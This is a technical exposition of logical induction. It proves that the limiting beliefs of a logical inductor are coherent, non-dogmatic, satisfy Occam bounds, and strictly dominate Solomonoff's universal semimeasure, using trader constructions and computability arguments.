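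A trader can still profit from sentences that are never settled. Suppose Γ proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ, and a trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for a total of $5. Once the deductive process has proved the disjunction, at least one of the two sentences is true in every plausible world, so the shares are worth at least $10. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could repeat the purchase and exploit the market.

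*Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan 2016) describes the criterion as a weak "no Dutch book" condition. A Dutch book is a set of bets that is certain to lose money for the person who accepts it. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a reasoner whose probabilities are incoherent will accept one. A bounded reasoner can't avoid every Dutch book, because a bookie who knows one theorem that the reasoner doesn't can make a sure profit. A logical inductor can lose money in this way too, and the criterion only rules out losing an unlimited amount to an efficient trader whose own risk is limited.

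This is enough to handle the digits of π. Suppose the day-n price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" were below 9 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy a share on such a day, wait for the deductive process to settle that digit, and then buy another. If about a tenth of these shares pay $1, the trader makes at least a cent per share on average, so the market is not a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price must tend to 10 cents, provided that no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out digits among which the frequency of 7s differs from a tenth.

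### Why prices converge to coherent probabilities

The price of each sentence must converge. If the price of φ fell below 40 cents and rose above 60 cents infinitely often, a trader could repeatedly buy one share below 40 cents and sell it above 60, making at least 20 cents each time.

The trader in the proof never holds more than one share. If it bought 10 shares in one cycle, 100 in the next and 1,000 in the one after, it would profit from every completed cycle, but its risks would keep growing and its net worth would not be bounded below. To make its orders continuous, it buys gradually as the price falls from 45 cents to 40 and sells gradually as the price rises from 55 cents to 60. It still makes at least 10 cents on each share and never risks more than 45 cents, so it exploits the market. Therefore, in a logical inductor, Pₙ(φ) converges for every φ, and the limits are called the limiting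 beliefs, P∞.

Similar traders force P∞ to be coherent, which requires the three conditions given earlier. If Γ proves φ but the price of φ converges to 90 cents, a trader can wait for the proof and for the price to settle, then buy a share every day at a profit of about 10 cents. If Γ refutes φ but the price of φ converges to 10 cents, a trader can sell a share every day instead.

For the remaining condition, suppose Γ proves that φ and ψ are not both true. Let the price of φ converge to 30 cents, that of ψ to 40 cents, and that of "φ or ψ" to 80 cents. Each day, a trader sells a share of "φ or ψ" for 80 cents and buys one share each of φ and ψ for a total of 70. In every plausible world, the share it sold is worth the same as the two it bought together, so it keeps the 10 cents. If the price of "φ or ψ" were instead below the sum of the other two, the trader would reverse the trade.

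These traders must not start trading until the proof has appeared and the prices have nearly settled, and possibly nobody knows when that is. The argument still works because a suitable starting day exists, and a trader with that day written into its program is efficient. The criterion therefore applies to that trader even if nobody can identify it.

P∞ is therefore a probability distribution over the worlds consistent with Γ, by Gaifman's result. It is also limit-computable, because a program can compute each day's prices and those prices converge. It resembles the two Demski priors in both respects.

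### How to build one

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a computable logical inductor for every deductive process. Their program lists all efficient traders by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit. It runs a copy of each trader with every whole-dollar budget, scaling down any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. It then adds up the copies' orders to form one combined trader, giving weight 2^(−i−b) to the copy of trader i with a budget of b dollars. If any single trader exploits the market, so does the combined trader, because the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2.

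The program then sets the day's prices so that the combined trader can gain almost nothing. Suppose we adjust each price by adding the number of shares the combined trader orders at the current prices, then raise any result below 0 to 0 and lower any result above 1 to 1. This adjustment is continuous, so by Brouwer's fixed point theorem some list of prices stays the same under it. At those prices, the combined trader orders nothing except perhaps shares that it buys for $1 or sells for $0, and it can't profit from either kind of trade. The program searches through rational prices until it finds a list at which the combined trader can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n in any world. The total gain over all days is then at most $1, so the combined trader does not exploit the market, and neither does any efficient trader.

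### Non-dogmatism

Coherence leaves open what P∞ does with sentences that Γ neither proves nor refutes. The non-dogmatism theorem excludes the extreme values:

- If Γ does not refute φ, then P∞(φ) > 0.
- If Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) < 1.

For the first part, suppose Γ doesn't refute φ but the price of φ tends to 0. A trader can buy one share when the price falls below 1/2, another when it falls below 1/4, another when it falls below 1/8, and so on. It spends less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar in total, while the number of shares it owns grows without limit. Since Γ doesn't refute φ, there is always a plausible world in which φ is true, and in that world each share is worth $1. The trader's plausible net worth is therefore at least −$1 and has no upper bound, so the trader exploits the market.

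If the price instead converges to 0.003, the trader buys its eighth share when the price falls below 1/256 and may never buy a ninth, since 1/512 is less than 0.003. Its plausible net worth then stays below $8, and there is no contradiction. The second part of the theorem follows from applying the first part to "not φ".

This argument works because the definition of exploitation counts gains even if they occur in only one plausible world. If Γ leaves φ undecided, the trader never collects any money, but it has still built up an unlimited bet on φ for a limited stake, which a logical inductor's prices must not allow.

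The theorem restricts only the limiting probability. A logical inductor may give an undecided sentence probability 0 on any particular day, since changing its probabilities on finitely many days never stops it from being a logical inductor.

*A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) connects non-dogmatism to learning. Updating on a new fact φ means dividing by the probability of φ, so the update is undefined if that probability is 0. A non-dogmatic reasoner can update on any sentence that Γ does not refute.

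The theorem has the same drawback for generalizations as the Demski prior. A logical inductor over PA gives "PA is consistent" a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1, but it learns every bounded version. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability it gives on day n to "no proof of a contradiction from PA has f(n) or fewer symbols" tends to 1.

### From many small profits to one large one

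Non-dogmatism gives each consistent sentence a positive limiting probability, but these limits could shrink arbitrarily fast from one sentence to the next. The stronger theorems need bounds that hold for many sentences at once. If such a bound fails, we can typically find one trader that turns $1 into $10, another that turns $1 into $100, and so on, but perhaps no single trader with unlimited gains. Garrabrant and colleagues solve this problem with a lemma on families of traders.

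**Lemma.** Let T¹, T², T³, … be traders for which a single program can write out the strategy of Tᵏ for day n in time polynomial in k and n. Suppose each Tᵏ only buys shares, starts no earlier than day k, and spends at most $1 in total. If, for every k, the plausible net worth of Tᵏ reaches at least k dollars at some time, then the market is not a logical inductor.

To see why, we can combine the traders into one that makes the trades of T⁴ at 1/2 their size, those of T¹⁶ at 1/4, those of T⁶⁴ at 1/8, and in general those of the trader numbered 4^j at 2^(−j). The combined trader spends at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 dollar, so its net worth is never below −$1.

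At some time, the trader numbered 4^j has a net worth of at least 4^j dollars in some plausible world. The combined trader's portion of this is worth 2^(−j) × 4^j = 2^j dollars. In the same world, its other portions can lose at most $1 between them, so its net worth is at least 2^j − 1 dollars. For j = 10 this is $1,023, and it has no upper bound as j grows. The combined trader is also efficient, because on day n only the traders with 4^j ≤ n have started. It therefore exploits the market. ∎

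### Positive probability for a whole theory

Many theories, including ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, have infinitely many axioms. Let Γ be pure first-order logic, in a language with a symbol "∈" about which Γ has no axioms. If ZFC is consistent, each of its axioms is consistent with Γ, so non-dogmatism gives each one a positive probability. But if each had probability 1/2 independently of the others, the probability that the first ten are all true would be 1/1024, and the probability that all of the axioms are true would be 0.

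The uniform non-dogmatism theorem rules this out. Let φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on be any list of sentences that a program can print, and suppose that all of them together are consistent with Γ. Then there is a number ε > 0 such that, for every n,

P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε.

To apply this to ZFC, let φₙ be the conjunction of its first n axioms. The probability of φₙ falls as n grows, but never below ε. Since P∞ is a probability distribution over worlds, the worlds in which all of ZFC's axioms hold have a total probability of at least ε.

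The lemma gives a short proof. From day k on, let trader Tᵏ buy shares of any sentence printed so far whose price is below 1/(k + 1) dollars, until it holds k + 1 shares in total. It spends at most $1. To keep its orders continuous, it buys gradually as a price falls from 1/(k + 1) to half that amount. (If the program that prints the list is slow, the trader works with whatever has appeared so far.)

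If no ε worked, then for every k some sentence on the list would have a limiting price below 1/(2k + 2). Tᵏ would eventually complete its purchase of k + 1 shares, perhaps spread over several sentences. All the sentences on the list are true together in some world consistent with Γ, and in that world the shares are worth k + 1 dollars. The net worth of Tᵏ would be at least k, which contradicts the lemma. ∎

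Uniform non-dogmatism helps a reasoner predict bits in a way that non-dogmatism alone does not. The coherent assignment that treats each fresh predicate as a separate fair coin gives every finite string a positive probability, so it can satisfy non-dogmatism, yet it never learns from the bits. It gives the first n bits of the alternating sequence a probability of 2^(−n), which tends to 0, so it violates uniform non-dogmatism. Under P∞, the probability of these bits falls with n but stays above some fixed ε > 0. The ratio of each probability to the one before it must therefore tend to 1, and this ratio is the probability that P∞ gives to the next bit in the pattern, given the earlier bits.

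The theorem also lets us add axioms to an existing logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor over Γ on one more axiom of a theory each day gives a logical inductor over Γ together with the whole theory. We can therefore turn a logical inductor over pure logic into one over PA by conditioning on PA's axioms. The proof uses uniform non-dogmatism to show that the denominator of the conditional probability, which is the probability of the conjunction of the axioms added so far, does not approach 0.

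### The Occam bounds

Uniform non-dogmatism provides an ε for each list but no indication of how ε depends on the list. For single sentences, Garrabrant and colleagues prove a bound that does depend on the sentence in a known way. Write κ(φ) for the prefix complexity of the sentence φ. There is a constant C > 0 such that, for every sentence φ that Γ does not refute,

P∞(φ) ≥ C·2^(−κ(φ)).

Similarly, if Γ does not prove φ, then P∞(φ) ≤ 1 − C·2^(−κ(φ)). The same C works for all sentences, but it depends on the logical inductor and on the universal machine that defines κ, since a different machine changes κ by at most a constant.

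The proof uses two facts about the numbers 2^(−κ(φ)). Their sum over all sentences is at most 1, because the inputs that define κ are self-delimiting. They are also lower semicomputable, since a program can keep track of the shortest input found so far that prints φ. Let aₙ(φ) be the estimate of 2^(−κ(φ)) that a trader can compute by day n. This estimate never exceeds 2^(−κ(φ)) and converges to it.

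Now define trader Tᵏ. From day k on, it goes through the first n sentences in some fixed list of all sentences. Whenever it finds a sentence φ with

Pₙ(φ) < aₙ(φ)/(k + 1),

it buys shares of φ until it holds k + 1 of them. Again it buys gradually, and it completes the purchase only if the price is at most half this threshold.

For example, if k = 3, the sentence has a prefix complexity of 10 bits, and the estimate has reached its final value of 1/1024, then the threshold is 1/4096. If the price falls well below that, T³ buys four shares for less than 1/1024 of a dollar in total. The four shares are worth $4 in a world where the sentence is true.

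Tᵏ buys at most k + 1 shares of any sentence φ, each for less than 2^(−κ(φ))/(k + 1) dollars, so it spends at most 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars on φ. These limits sum to at most $1 over all sentences, so Tᵏ spends at most $1 in total.

Suppose that no constant C satisfies the bound. Then for every k there is a sentence φ that Γ does not refute and for which

P∞(φ) < 2^(−κ(φ))/(2k + 2).

The price of φ converges to the left-hand side, and aₙ(φ)/(2k + 2) converges to the right-hand side. From some day on, the price is therefore below half the threshold, and Tᵏ completes its purchase of k + 1 shares of φ. Since Γ doesn't refute φ, some plausible world makes φ true. In that world these shares are worth k + 1 dollars, and all the other shares that Tᵏ holds are worth at least nothing. Having spent at most $1, Tᵏ has a net worth of at least k. This is true for every k, so by the lemma the market is not a logical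 inductor, which contradicts our assumption. A suitable C must therefore exist. ∎

The upper bound follows by applying the lower bound to "not φ". A short program can convert any description of φ into a description of "not φ", so their prefix complexities differ by at most a constant, which we can absorb into C.

This result implies non-dogmatism, since C·2^(−κ(φ)) is positive for every φ. The modified Demski prior has nearly the same lower bound, but its preference for short descriptions comes directly from the coin flips that generate the programs. In a logical inductor, the preference comes from the budget of a trader that has $1 to spread over infinitely many sentences and would profit if the market underpriced them. The proof would also work with any other weights that sum to at most 1 and that a program can approximate from below, though the constant depends on the weights. By a theorem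 of Levin's, no such weights exceed 2^(−κ(φ)) by more than a constant factor, so they would not give an essentially better bound.

The proof gives no value for C, because it only derives a contradiction from the assumption that no C exists. We therefore can't use it to calculate a minimum probability for any particular sentence. We can still compare two sentences: if one has a description 20 bits longer than the other's, its guaranteed minimum is about a million times smaller. A sentence with a long description can have a probability much higher than its minimum. For example, a theorem has a limiting probability of 1 even if its description is long.

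For predicting bits, the bound is too weak to show that P∞ dominates M. The sentence that corresponds to a string x has about the same prefix complexity as x, so the theorem gives P∞(x) a lower bound of a constant times 2^(−K(x)). A program that prints the first n bits of the alternating sequence and then stops must specify n, which takes about 20 bits or more for most lengths near a million. The lower bound therefore tends to 0 as the string grows, although M gives all these strings at least a fixed positive probability. Uniform non-dogmatism gives a fixed minimum for this sequence, but it does not cover noisy data, because no program can list the outcomes of coin flips in advance. To prove dominance, Garrabrant and colleagues use a further family of traders, which buys shares in many strings at once.

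## Dominance of limiting beliefs over the universal semimeasure

The theorem that Garrabrant and colleagues prove with this further family of traders is about any logical inductor whose language contains fresh predicates b1, b2, b3, … for the bits. Let P∞(x) be the limiting probability of the sentence that corresponds to the string x. Then there is a constant C > 0 such that, for every finite string x,

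P∞(x) ≥ C·M(x).

The symbols have to be fresh, because if b1 were an axiom of Γ, P∞ would give the string 0 probability 0, while M(0) is positive.

The proof that the modified Demski prior satisfies the same inequality needs only one program, which the process draws with a known probability. A logical inductor is defined in terms of traders, with no random programs, so a proof for it has to turn any failure of the inequality into a trading strategy that exploits the market.

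### How far the Occam bounds fall short

The Occam bounds show that P∞(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(x)), but this is too small to prove dominance over M when x is a typical string of coin flips. One of the machines in M's mixture copies its input to its output, so M(x) is at least a constant times 2^(−n) for every string x of length n. For typical strings, 2^(−K(x)) shrinks faster than 2^(−n) as n grows, because the values 2^(−K(x)) sum to at most 1 over the strings of all lengths together, whereas M can give a total of up to 1 to the strings of each length.

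Let s(n) be the sum of 2^(−K(x)) over the 2^n strings of length n. Since s(1) + s(2) + s(3) + … is at most 1, the average of s(n) over the first thousand lengths is at most 1/1000. If s(1000) is typical of these values, the average of 2^(−K(x)) over strings of 1,000 bits is at most about 2^(−1000)/1000, or roughly 2^(−1010).

The missing factor comes from marking where the string ends. A self-delimiting input for a random string of 1,000 bits has to contain those bits and a header giving their number. In the code from the first section, the header is ten 1s, a 0, and the ten binary digits of 1,000, so it takes 21 bits and the whole input takes 1,021, plus a constant. Better codes have shorter headers, but for most lengths near 1,000 no code gets the header much below 10 bits. M(x) requires no header because it counts every input whose output begins with x, including those on which the machine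 goes on printing. For strings of a million bits, the header in the first section's code takes 41 bits, and the minimum for most lengths is about 20. The Occam bound is then too small by a factor of about a million, compared with about a thousand for strings of 1,000 bits.

The weights 2^(−K(n))·M(x), where n is the length of x, sum to at most 1 over all strings, and a program can approximate them from below. By Levin's theorem, 2^(−K(x)) is therefore at least a constant times 2^(−K(n))·M(x). So the Occam bounds already limit the extra log loss of P∞ over M to K(n) bits plus a constant, and dominance removes the K(n) term.

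The other results about limiting beliefs can't close the gap, even in combination. For each sentence φ consistent with Γ, we pick one world in which φ is true and give that world probability ½·2^(−κ(φ)). We do the same for each consistent list of sentences that a program can print, with weights that sum to at most ½, and put any remaining probability on one more world. The resulting assignment is coherent and satisfies the Occam bounds and uniform non-dogmatism.

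But it does not dominate M. If it did, there would be some c > 0 such that every string of length n had probability at least c·2^(−n). All the probability is on a countable list of worlds, so some finite number k of them have all but at most c/2 of it. These k worlds account for at most k of the 2^n strings of length n, so the other strings would need a total probability of at least c(1 − k·2^(−n)). When 2^n > 2k, this is more than c/2, which is a contradiction because at most c/2 is left for them. A proof of dominance must therefore use the traders.

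### One dollar for all strings

Suppose that no C satisfies the theorem. As in the proof of the Occam bounds, we look for traders T¹, T², T³, … such that Tᵏ spends at most $1 and reaches a plausible net worth of at least k dollars. The lemma on families of traders rules out such a sequence for a logical inductor.

The trader behind the Occam bounds could set aside 2^(−κ(φ)) dollars for each sentence φ because these amounts sum to at most $1. Setting aside M(x) dollars for each string x would take infinitely many dollars, because the copying machine alone keeps M's total at each length above a fixed positive amount. Tᵏ instead has a single dollar for all strings, and it may return to the same string day after day.

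The trader also needs estimates of M. Since M is lower semicomputable, it can compute an estimate A(x, n) by day n that never exceeds M(x) and converges to M(x) as n grows. The convergence can be slow, since the proof only requires the estimate to get close eventually.

From day k on, Tᵏ goes through the first n strings in some fixed list of all finite strings and looks for those with

Pₙ(x) < A(x, n)/(2(k + 1)).

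Each day it buys up to one share of each such string. The amount again increases gradually as the price falls below the threshold, reaching a full share when the price is at most half the threshold. For k = 3, it starts to buy when the price is below an eighth of the estimate and buys a full share at a sixteenth.

The trader also never buys more shares in one purchase than it has dollars left, so with 60 cents left it buys at most 0.6 of a share. Since no share costs more than $1, it can't overspend. One program can write out the strategies of all these traders in polynomial time, as the lemma requires.

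### The mean payout

Garrabrant and colleagues measure how well Tᵏ spends its dollar by the mean payout of its holdings, which is the sum, over all strings x, of M(x) times the number of shares of x that it has bought. This is the average amount paid if we run the universal machine on coin flips and pay $1 for every share whose string begins the output, because each share of x then pays with probability M(x). The trader never has to calculate the mean payout, which appears only in the proof.

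Whenever Tᵏ buys a share of x, the price is below M(x)/(2(k + 1)), because the estimate never exceeds M(x). Every dollar Tᵏ spends therefore adds more than 2(k + 1) dollars to the mean payout.

It follows that the mean payout eventually reaches k + 1 dollars. If Tᵏ ever spends 50 cents in total, this is immediate. If it never does, it always has more than 50 cents left, and here we use the assumption that no C works. It means that some string x has

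P∞(x) < M(x)/(8(k + 1)).

From some day on, the price of x is below the right-hand side and the estimate A(x, n) is above M(x)/2. The price is then less than half of the trader's threshold. Tᵏ tries to buy a full share of x every day, and it has enough money left to buy at least half of one. The mean payout therefore rises by at least M(x)/2 each day and eventually exceeds k + 1. (The printed proof gives the daily increase as M(x), but any fixed positive amount is enough.) With k = 3 and M(x) = 2^(−20), this could take over 8 million days after the price and the estimate have settled within these bounds, and the lemma gives no time bound.

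### From the mean payout to a world

A large mean payout doesn't guarantee a large net worth, because net worth is calculated in a single world and the trader may hold shares of many strings that can't all be beginnings of the same sequence. In a toy case with k = 3 and four strings, a simplified trader buys one whole share of each string per day at constant prices, and its dollar lasts ten days.

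| String | M | Price | Shares | Cost | Added to mean payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | $0.04 | 10 | $0.40 | $5.00 |
| 00 | 0.24 | $0.02 | 10 | $0.20 | $2.40 |
| 01 | 0.24 | $0.02 | 10 | $0.20 | $2.40 |
| 10 | 0.24 | $0.02 | 10 | $0.20 | $2.40 |
| Total | | | | $1.00 | $12.20 |

The prices are coherent because shares of 00 and 01 together cost as much as a share of 0, and a share of 11 costs the remaining 94 cents. The market therefore assigns a 94% probability to the sequence beginning with 11. Each of the four given prices is less than an eighth of the corresponding probability under M.

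If the sequence begins with 00, the shares of 0 and of 00 both pay, for a total of $20. The total is also $20 if the sequence begins with 01, $10 if it begins with 10, and $0 if it begins with 11.

Under M, the machine's output begins with 00 with probability 0.24, with 01 with probability 0.24 and with 10 with probability 0.24. With probability 0.02 the machine prints a single 0 and stalls, in which case only the ten shares of 0 pay. The average is

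0.24 × 20 + 0.24 × 20 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.02 × 10 = 12.2,

which matches the table. An average can't be greater than the largest of the numbers that go into it, so at least one output must pay $12.20 or more. In this case two kinds of output pay $20, which leaves a net worth of $19 after the cost of the shares.

The general argument is the same. If the mean payout is at least k + 1 dollars, the shares pay at least that much on some output of the universal machine. That output may be finite because the machine stalled, but we can extend it to any infinite sequence that begins with it. The shares that already paid still pay on the extension, and others may pay too.

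As in the proof for the modified Demski prior, some world consistent with Γ contains exactly this sequence, and the deductive process never rules it out. In this world the trader's shares are worth at least k + 1 dollars and have cost it at most $1, so its net worth is at least k. This holds for every k. By the lemma, the market is not a logical inductor, which contradicts our assumption. Some C > 0 must therefore satisfy the theorem. ∎

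In the toy market, the trader loses its whole dollar in every world where the sequence begins with 11, and the definition of exploitation allows this loss.

The proof uses the facts that a program can approximate M from below and that M is a semimeasure, which makes the mean payout an average over possible outputs. It does not use M's universality. Garrabrant and colleagues' 2017 paper accordingly describes logical inductors as approximating a distribution that dominates any lower semicomputable semimeasure. Stating the theorem for M covers all such semimeasures at once, because M dominates each of them.

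### Why the construction of the inductor does not matter

The traders in the proof base their trades on prices and their own estimates of M, regardless of how the prices are computed. The proof's only assumption about the market is that no efficient trader exploits it. The theorem therefore holds for the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct and for any other market that meets the criterion, including one designed without bit sequences in mind. It also holds whatever order the theorems of Γ appear in, since none of them rules out a sequence of bits.

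For the Demski priors, dominance depends on what the process draws. For logical inductors, it is a consequence of the definition.

### What the constant depends on

The theorem is too general to give a value for C, because no single value works for all logical inductors. To see why, suppose we permute the symbols b1 to b40 in any logical inductor over Γ. The resulting market is also a logical inductor over Γ, because Γ has no axioms about these symbols.

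There are about 1.4 × 10^11 strings with twenty 0s and twenty 1s. Their probabilities under P∞ sum to at most 1, so at least one has probability at most 1 in 1.4 × 10^11. A suitable permutation transfers this probability to the alternating string 0101…01. M gives every alternating string, however long, at least some fixed positive probability. By permuting more symbols, we can therefore make the ratio of P∞ to M on such a string as small as we like.

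C also depends on the universal machine. For any logical inductor, some string x of 1,000 bits has P∞(x) ≤ 2^(−1000). We can design a universal machine that prints x if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs the old machine on the rest of its input. This machine's version of M gives x a probability of at least 1/2, so C is at most 2^(−999). The theorem still holds for every universal machine, because the different versions of M dominate one another.

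As with the Occam bounds, the proof does not give a value for the constant, even for a particular inductor and machine. The criterion rules out unlimited gains but does not specify a limit for any trader.

The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues sets such a limit, which lets us calculate a constant. Their combined trader gains at most $1, and the other copies' weighted losses total at most $2. The copy of trader i with a budget of b dollars has weight 2^(−i−b), so its plausible net worth is at most 3 × 2^(i+b) dollars.

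The algorithm can list the traders in any order, so we can put T¹³ first. T¹³ always spends less than $1, so its copy with a budget of $1 makes the same trades, and its net worth can't exceed 3 × 2² = 12 dollars. But if P∞(x) were below M(x)/112 for any string x, the argument above with k = 13 would give T¹³ a net worth of at least $13. So C = 1/112 works for this inductor, and the log loss of P∞ never exceeds that of M by more than 7 bits.

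This constant is so good only because we arranged the list to suit the theorem. If the combined trader from the lemma is in place i, a similar calculation gives a C of about 2^(−2i−9). In an ordinary list of programs, a program with a code of 1,000 bits comes around place 2^1000. The exponent in C, which caps the extra loss in bits, would then have about 300 digits, making the cap useless for any data that anyone will ever have.

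It is also unclear how much two inductors can differ. *What are universal inductors again* describes a variant called a universal inductor, which is in effect a logical inductor over bitstrings. One can turn it into a logical inductor for PA or ZFC by letting each bit stand for a sentence and conditioning on the bits of the proven theorems. *Universal Inductors* poses the open question of whether the limiting beliefs of any two universal inductors must dominate each other. If they need not, one inductor's loss could exceed another's by an unbounded amount, even though neither's loss ever exceeds M's by more than a fixed number of bits.

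## Why the dominance is strict

The relation between P∞ and M is one-sided. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that M does not dominate P∞: for every constant C, however large, there is a finite string x with

P∞(x) > C·M(x).

For every constant C, there is a string on which M loses at least log2(C) bits more than P∞, so M's extra loss has no upper bound. The proof uses a set of infinite sequences to which P∞ gives positive probability and M gives zero probability.

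### Two sets that no program can separate

Number all programs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and run each on the input 0. Let A0 be the set of programs that halt and output 0, and A1 the set of those that halt and output 1. The remaining programs run forever or output something else.

A separating sequence is an infinite sequence of bits whose nth bit is 0 if program n is in A0 and 1 if it is in A1. The other bits can be anything. For example, suppose program 1 outputs 1, program 2 never halts, program 3 outputs 0 and program 4 outputs 17. A separating sequence can then begin with 1000, 1001, 1100 or 1101.

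No program can print a separating sequence. Suppose a program S did. By a standard construction, we can write a program D that uses its own number d. D runs S until S prints its dth bit, then outputs the opposite bit. If the dth bit is 1, D outputs 0 and belongs to A0, so the bit should have been 0. If the dth bit is 0, D outputs 1 and belongs to A1, so the bit should have been 1. Computability theorists call two sets with this property recursively inseparable.

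A program can, however, list the members of both sets by running all programs in parallel, without determining in advance which ones will halt. It prints "bn" whenever program n outputs 1 and "not bn" whenever program n outputs 0. The listed sentences are together consistent with Γ, because the predicates are fresh and no program outputs both 0 and 1. By uniform non-dogmatism, there is an ε > 0 such that, for every k, P∞ gives the conjunction of the first k sentences a probability of at least ε. The separating sequences therefore have a total probability of at least ε under P∞.

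### A majority vote over M

Let Sₙ be the set of length-n prefixes of separating sequences, and let M(Sₙ) be the sum of M(x) over these strings. Every string in Sₙ₊₁ extends one in Sₙ, and M is a semimeasure, so M(Sₙ) never rises as n grows. It therefore has a limit r, and we want to show that r = 0.

Suppose instead that r = 0.5. Then there is some k with M(Sₖ) ≤ 0.6. To choose bit n, for n > k, a program can proceed as follows:

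1. Approximate M from below on all strings of length n that begin with a string in Sₖ.
2. Stop when the estimates total at least 0.45. They must reach this total, because these strings include all of Sₙ, and M(Sₙ) is at least 0.5.
3. Add up the estimates for the strings that end in 0 and for those that end in 1, and choose the bit with the larger sum.

The chosen bit has a sum of at least 0.225. If it were wrong, no string that ends in it would belong to Sₙ, and M(Sₙ) would be at most 0.6 − 0.225 = 0.375. But M(Sₙ) is at least 0.5, so the vote is never wrong. The first k bits can be written into the program. It would then print a separating sequence, which is impossible. The same argument works for any r > 0 if we replace 0.6 by 1.2r and 0.45 by a rational number close to 0.9r. ∎

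The result for sets of strings implies one for single strings. For any C, we can choose n large enough that M(Sₙ) < ε/C. If P∞(x) were at most C·M(x) for every x in Sₙ, summing over Sₙ would give P∞(Sₙ) ≤ C·M(Sₙ) < ε. But P∞(Sₙ) is at least ε, so some string in Sₙ has P∞(x) > C·M(x). With ε = 1/1000 and M(Sₙ) equal to one in a billion, P∞ gives some string at least a million times the probability that M gives it, so M's loss on that string is at least about 20 bits larger.

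A single sequence can supply these strings for every C. Fix C and consider the separating sequences on which P∞ never exceeds C·M. Their total probability under P∞ is at most C·M(Sₙ) for every n, so it is 0. This holds for every positive integer C, and a countable union of sets of probability 0 has probability 0. On all the other separating sequences, M's extra loss eventually exceeds any given number of bits.

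### How slowly M falls behind

Bienvenu and Porter (2014), in *Deep Π⁰₁ Classes*, give a proof that also provides a rate, which they trace to Levin and Frank Stephan. It applies to sequences that extend a universal partial function with values 0 and 1, as the separating sequences do. They show that some computable function f satisfies M(S_f(k)) ≤ 2^(−k) for every k.

The proof reserves 2^(k+1) programs, which track the estimated total of M over the strings not yet ruled out. Whenever this total reaches 2^(−k), one of the programs halts and outputs the bit with the smaller share of it. This rules out strings whose total under M is at least 2^(−k−1). Since M's total over strings of one length is at most 1, this can happen at most 2^(k+1) times, so the reserved programs suffice.

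If the reserved programs take up a fixed fraction of the numbering, M(Sₙ) is at most a constant divided by n. It can't fall much faster, because a machine can draw a random number from 0 to n and run the first n programs until that many have halted with output 0 or 1. With probability 1/(n + 1), that is exactly how many ever will, and the machine can then print a string in Sₙ. Levin's *Forbidden Information* gives a success probability of about 1/(n·(log2 n)²) for a much wider class of such problems, and this figure includes the probability of choosing n. At n = 1,000,000, −log2 M(Sₙ) is therefore between about 20 and 29 bits, apart from constants. M's disadvantage on the set as a whole grows without limit, but only like the logarithm of the length.

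### Demski's proof with a truth predicate

Demski proved strictness for the modified Demski prior P with a different set of sequences. Some program prints the sentence "bn if and only if φₙ" for every n, where φₙ is the nth sentence in the language of PA. No φₙ contains any of the new predicates, which avoids the liar paradox. The list is consistent with PA, because in any model of PA we can make bn true exactly when φₙ is. The process therefore draws this program first with positive probability and keeps its list. The bits then record a complete and consistent extension of PA, so P gives positive probability to the set of sequences that record such an extension.

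To show that M gives this set probability 0, Demski starts from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, which implies that no program prints a complete and consistent extension of PA. The theorem leaves open whether a machine could produce one from endless coin flips. Randomness can sometimes help, because with probability 1 the flips themselves form a sequence that no program can print. Levin describes a case closer to completing PA, a theory that no program can complete, although choosing one axiom at random from each pair on a computable list completes it with probability 99%.

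A program that uses coin flips still has probability zero of computing a completion of PA. Demski credits this result to Antonín Kučera, while Bienvenu and Porter credit it to Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare. Levin derives it from two other theorems. Stephan proved that if a program can compute a completion of PA from a sequence that is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense, as almost every sequence of coin flips is, then some program can also compute from the same sequence which programs halt. De Leeuw, Moore, Shannon and Shapiro proved in 1956 that a machine fed coin flips can produce a particular infinite sequence with positive probability only if a program can print that sequence without them. No program can print the answers to the halting problem, so a machine fed coin flips has probability zero of producing them.

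The majority-vote argument gives another proof. If program n outputs 1 on input 0, PA proves that it does, and if it outputs 0, PA refutes the claim that it outputs 1. So the truth values that a completion of PA assigns to these claims form a separating sequence. If a machine printed completions of PA with positive probability, we could modify it to print separating sequences with positive probability, which the majority-vote argument shows is impossible.

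Demski stated his theorem for dominance over all events, but strictness also holds under the usual definition, which covers only finite strings. He doubted this and thought it would require a single sequence with positive weight under P and zero weight under M. A reply proved the two definitions equivalent, but only for measures, and M is not one. Bienvenu and Porter describe the largest measure that nowhere exceeds M. This measure counts only the runs in which the universal machine never stalls. For the set of completions, as for any set that a program can define by listing forbidden beginnings, the measure is 0 exactly when M's total over the permitted strings of length n tends to 0. Demski's proof shows that the measure is 0, so the total tends to 0. Adding up inequalities over strings, as before, then gives strictness under the usual definition without requiring the kind of sequence Demski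 had in mind.

### Why M's universality is no obstacle

M dominates every lower semicomputable semimeasure. Since it doesn't dominate P∞, P∞ can't be lower semicomputable. It is only limit-computable, so M's universality does not apply to it. (If we give the universal machine access to an oracle for the halting problem, the resulting version of M does dominate P∞.)

The separating sequences illustrate the difference. Suppose a monotone machine trying to print one has produced six bits, and program 7 is still running. If the machine waits for program 7 to halt, it may stall forever. If it prints a bit now, program 7 may later output the opposite bit, and the machine can't erase its own. In that case, every estimate of M still assigns this run's probability to strings with the wrong seventh bit.

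A list of sentences can leave b7 open and go on to b8. Similarly, a logical inductor can shift probability between strings when program 7 halts, because its prices can fall as well as rise. This is also why the majority vote fails for P∞. The vote relies on estimates that never fall, so that once the estimates for the wrong bit sum to 0.225, that probability is permanently unavailable to Sₙ. The inductor's prices on a given day don't guarantee this, because they can fall later.

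### Solomonoff's normalized version

Solomonoff preferred the measure we get by rescaling M's predictions. Like P∞, it dominates M, and the dominance is strict because every measure that dominates M does so strictly.

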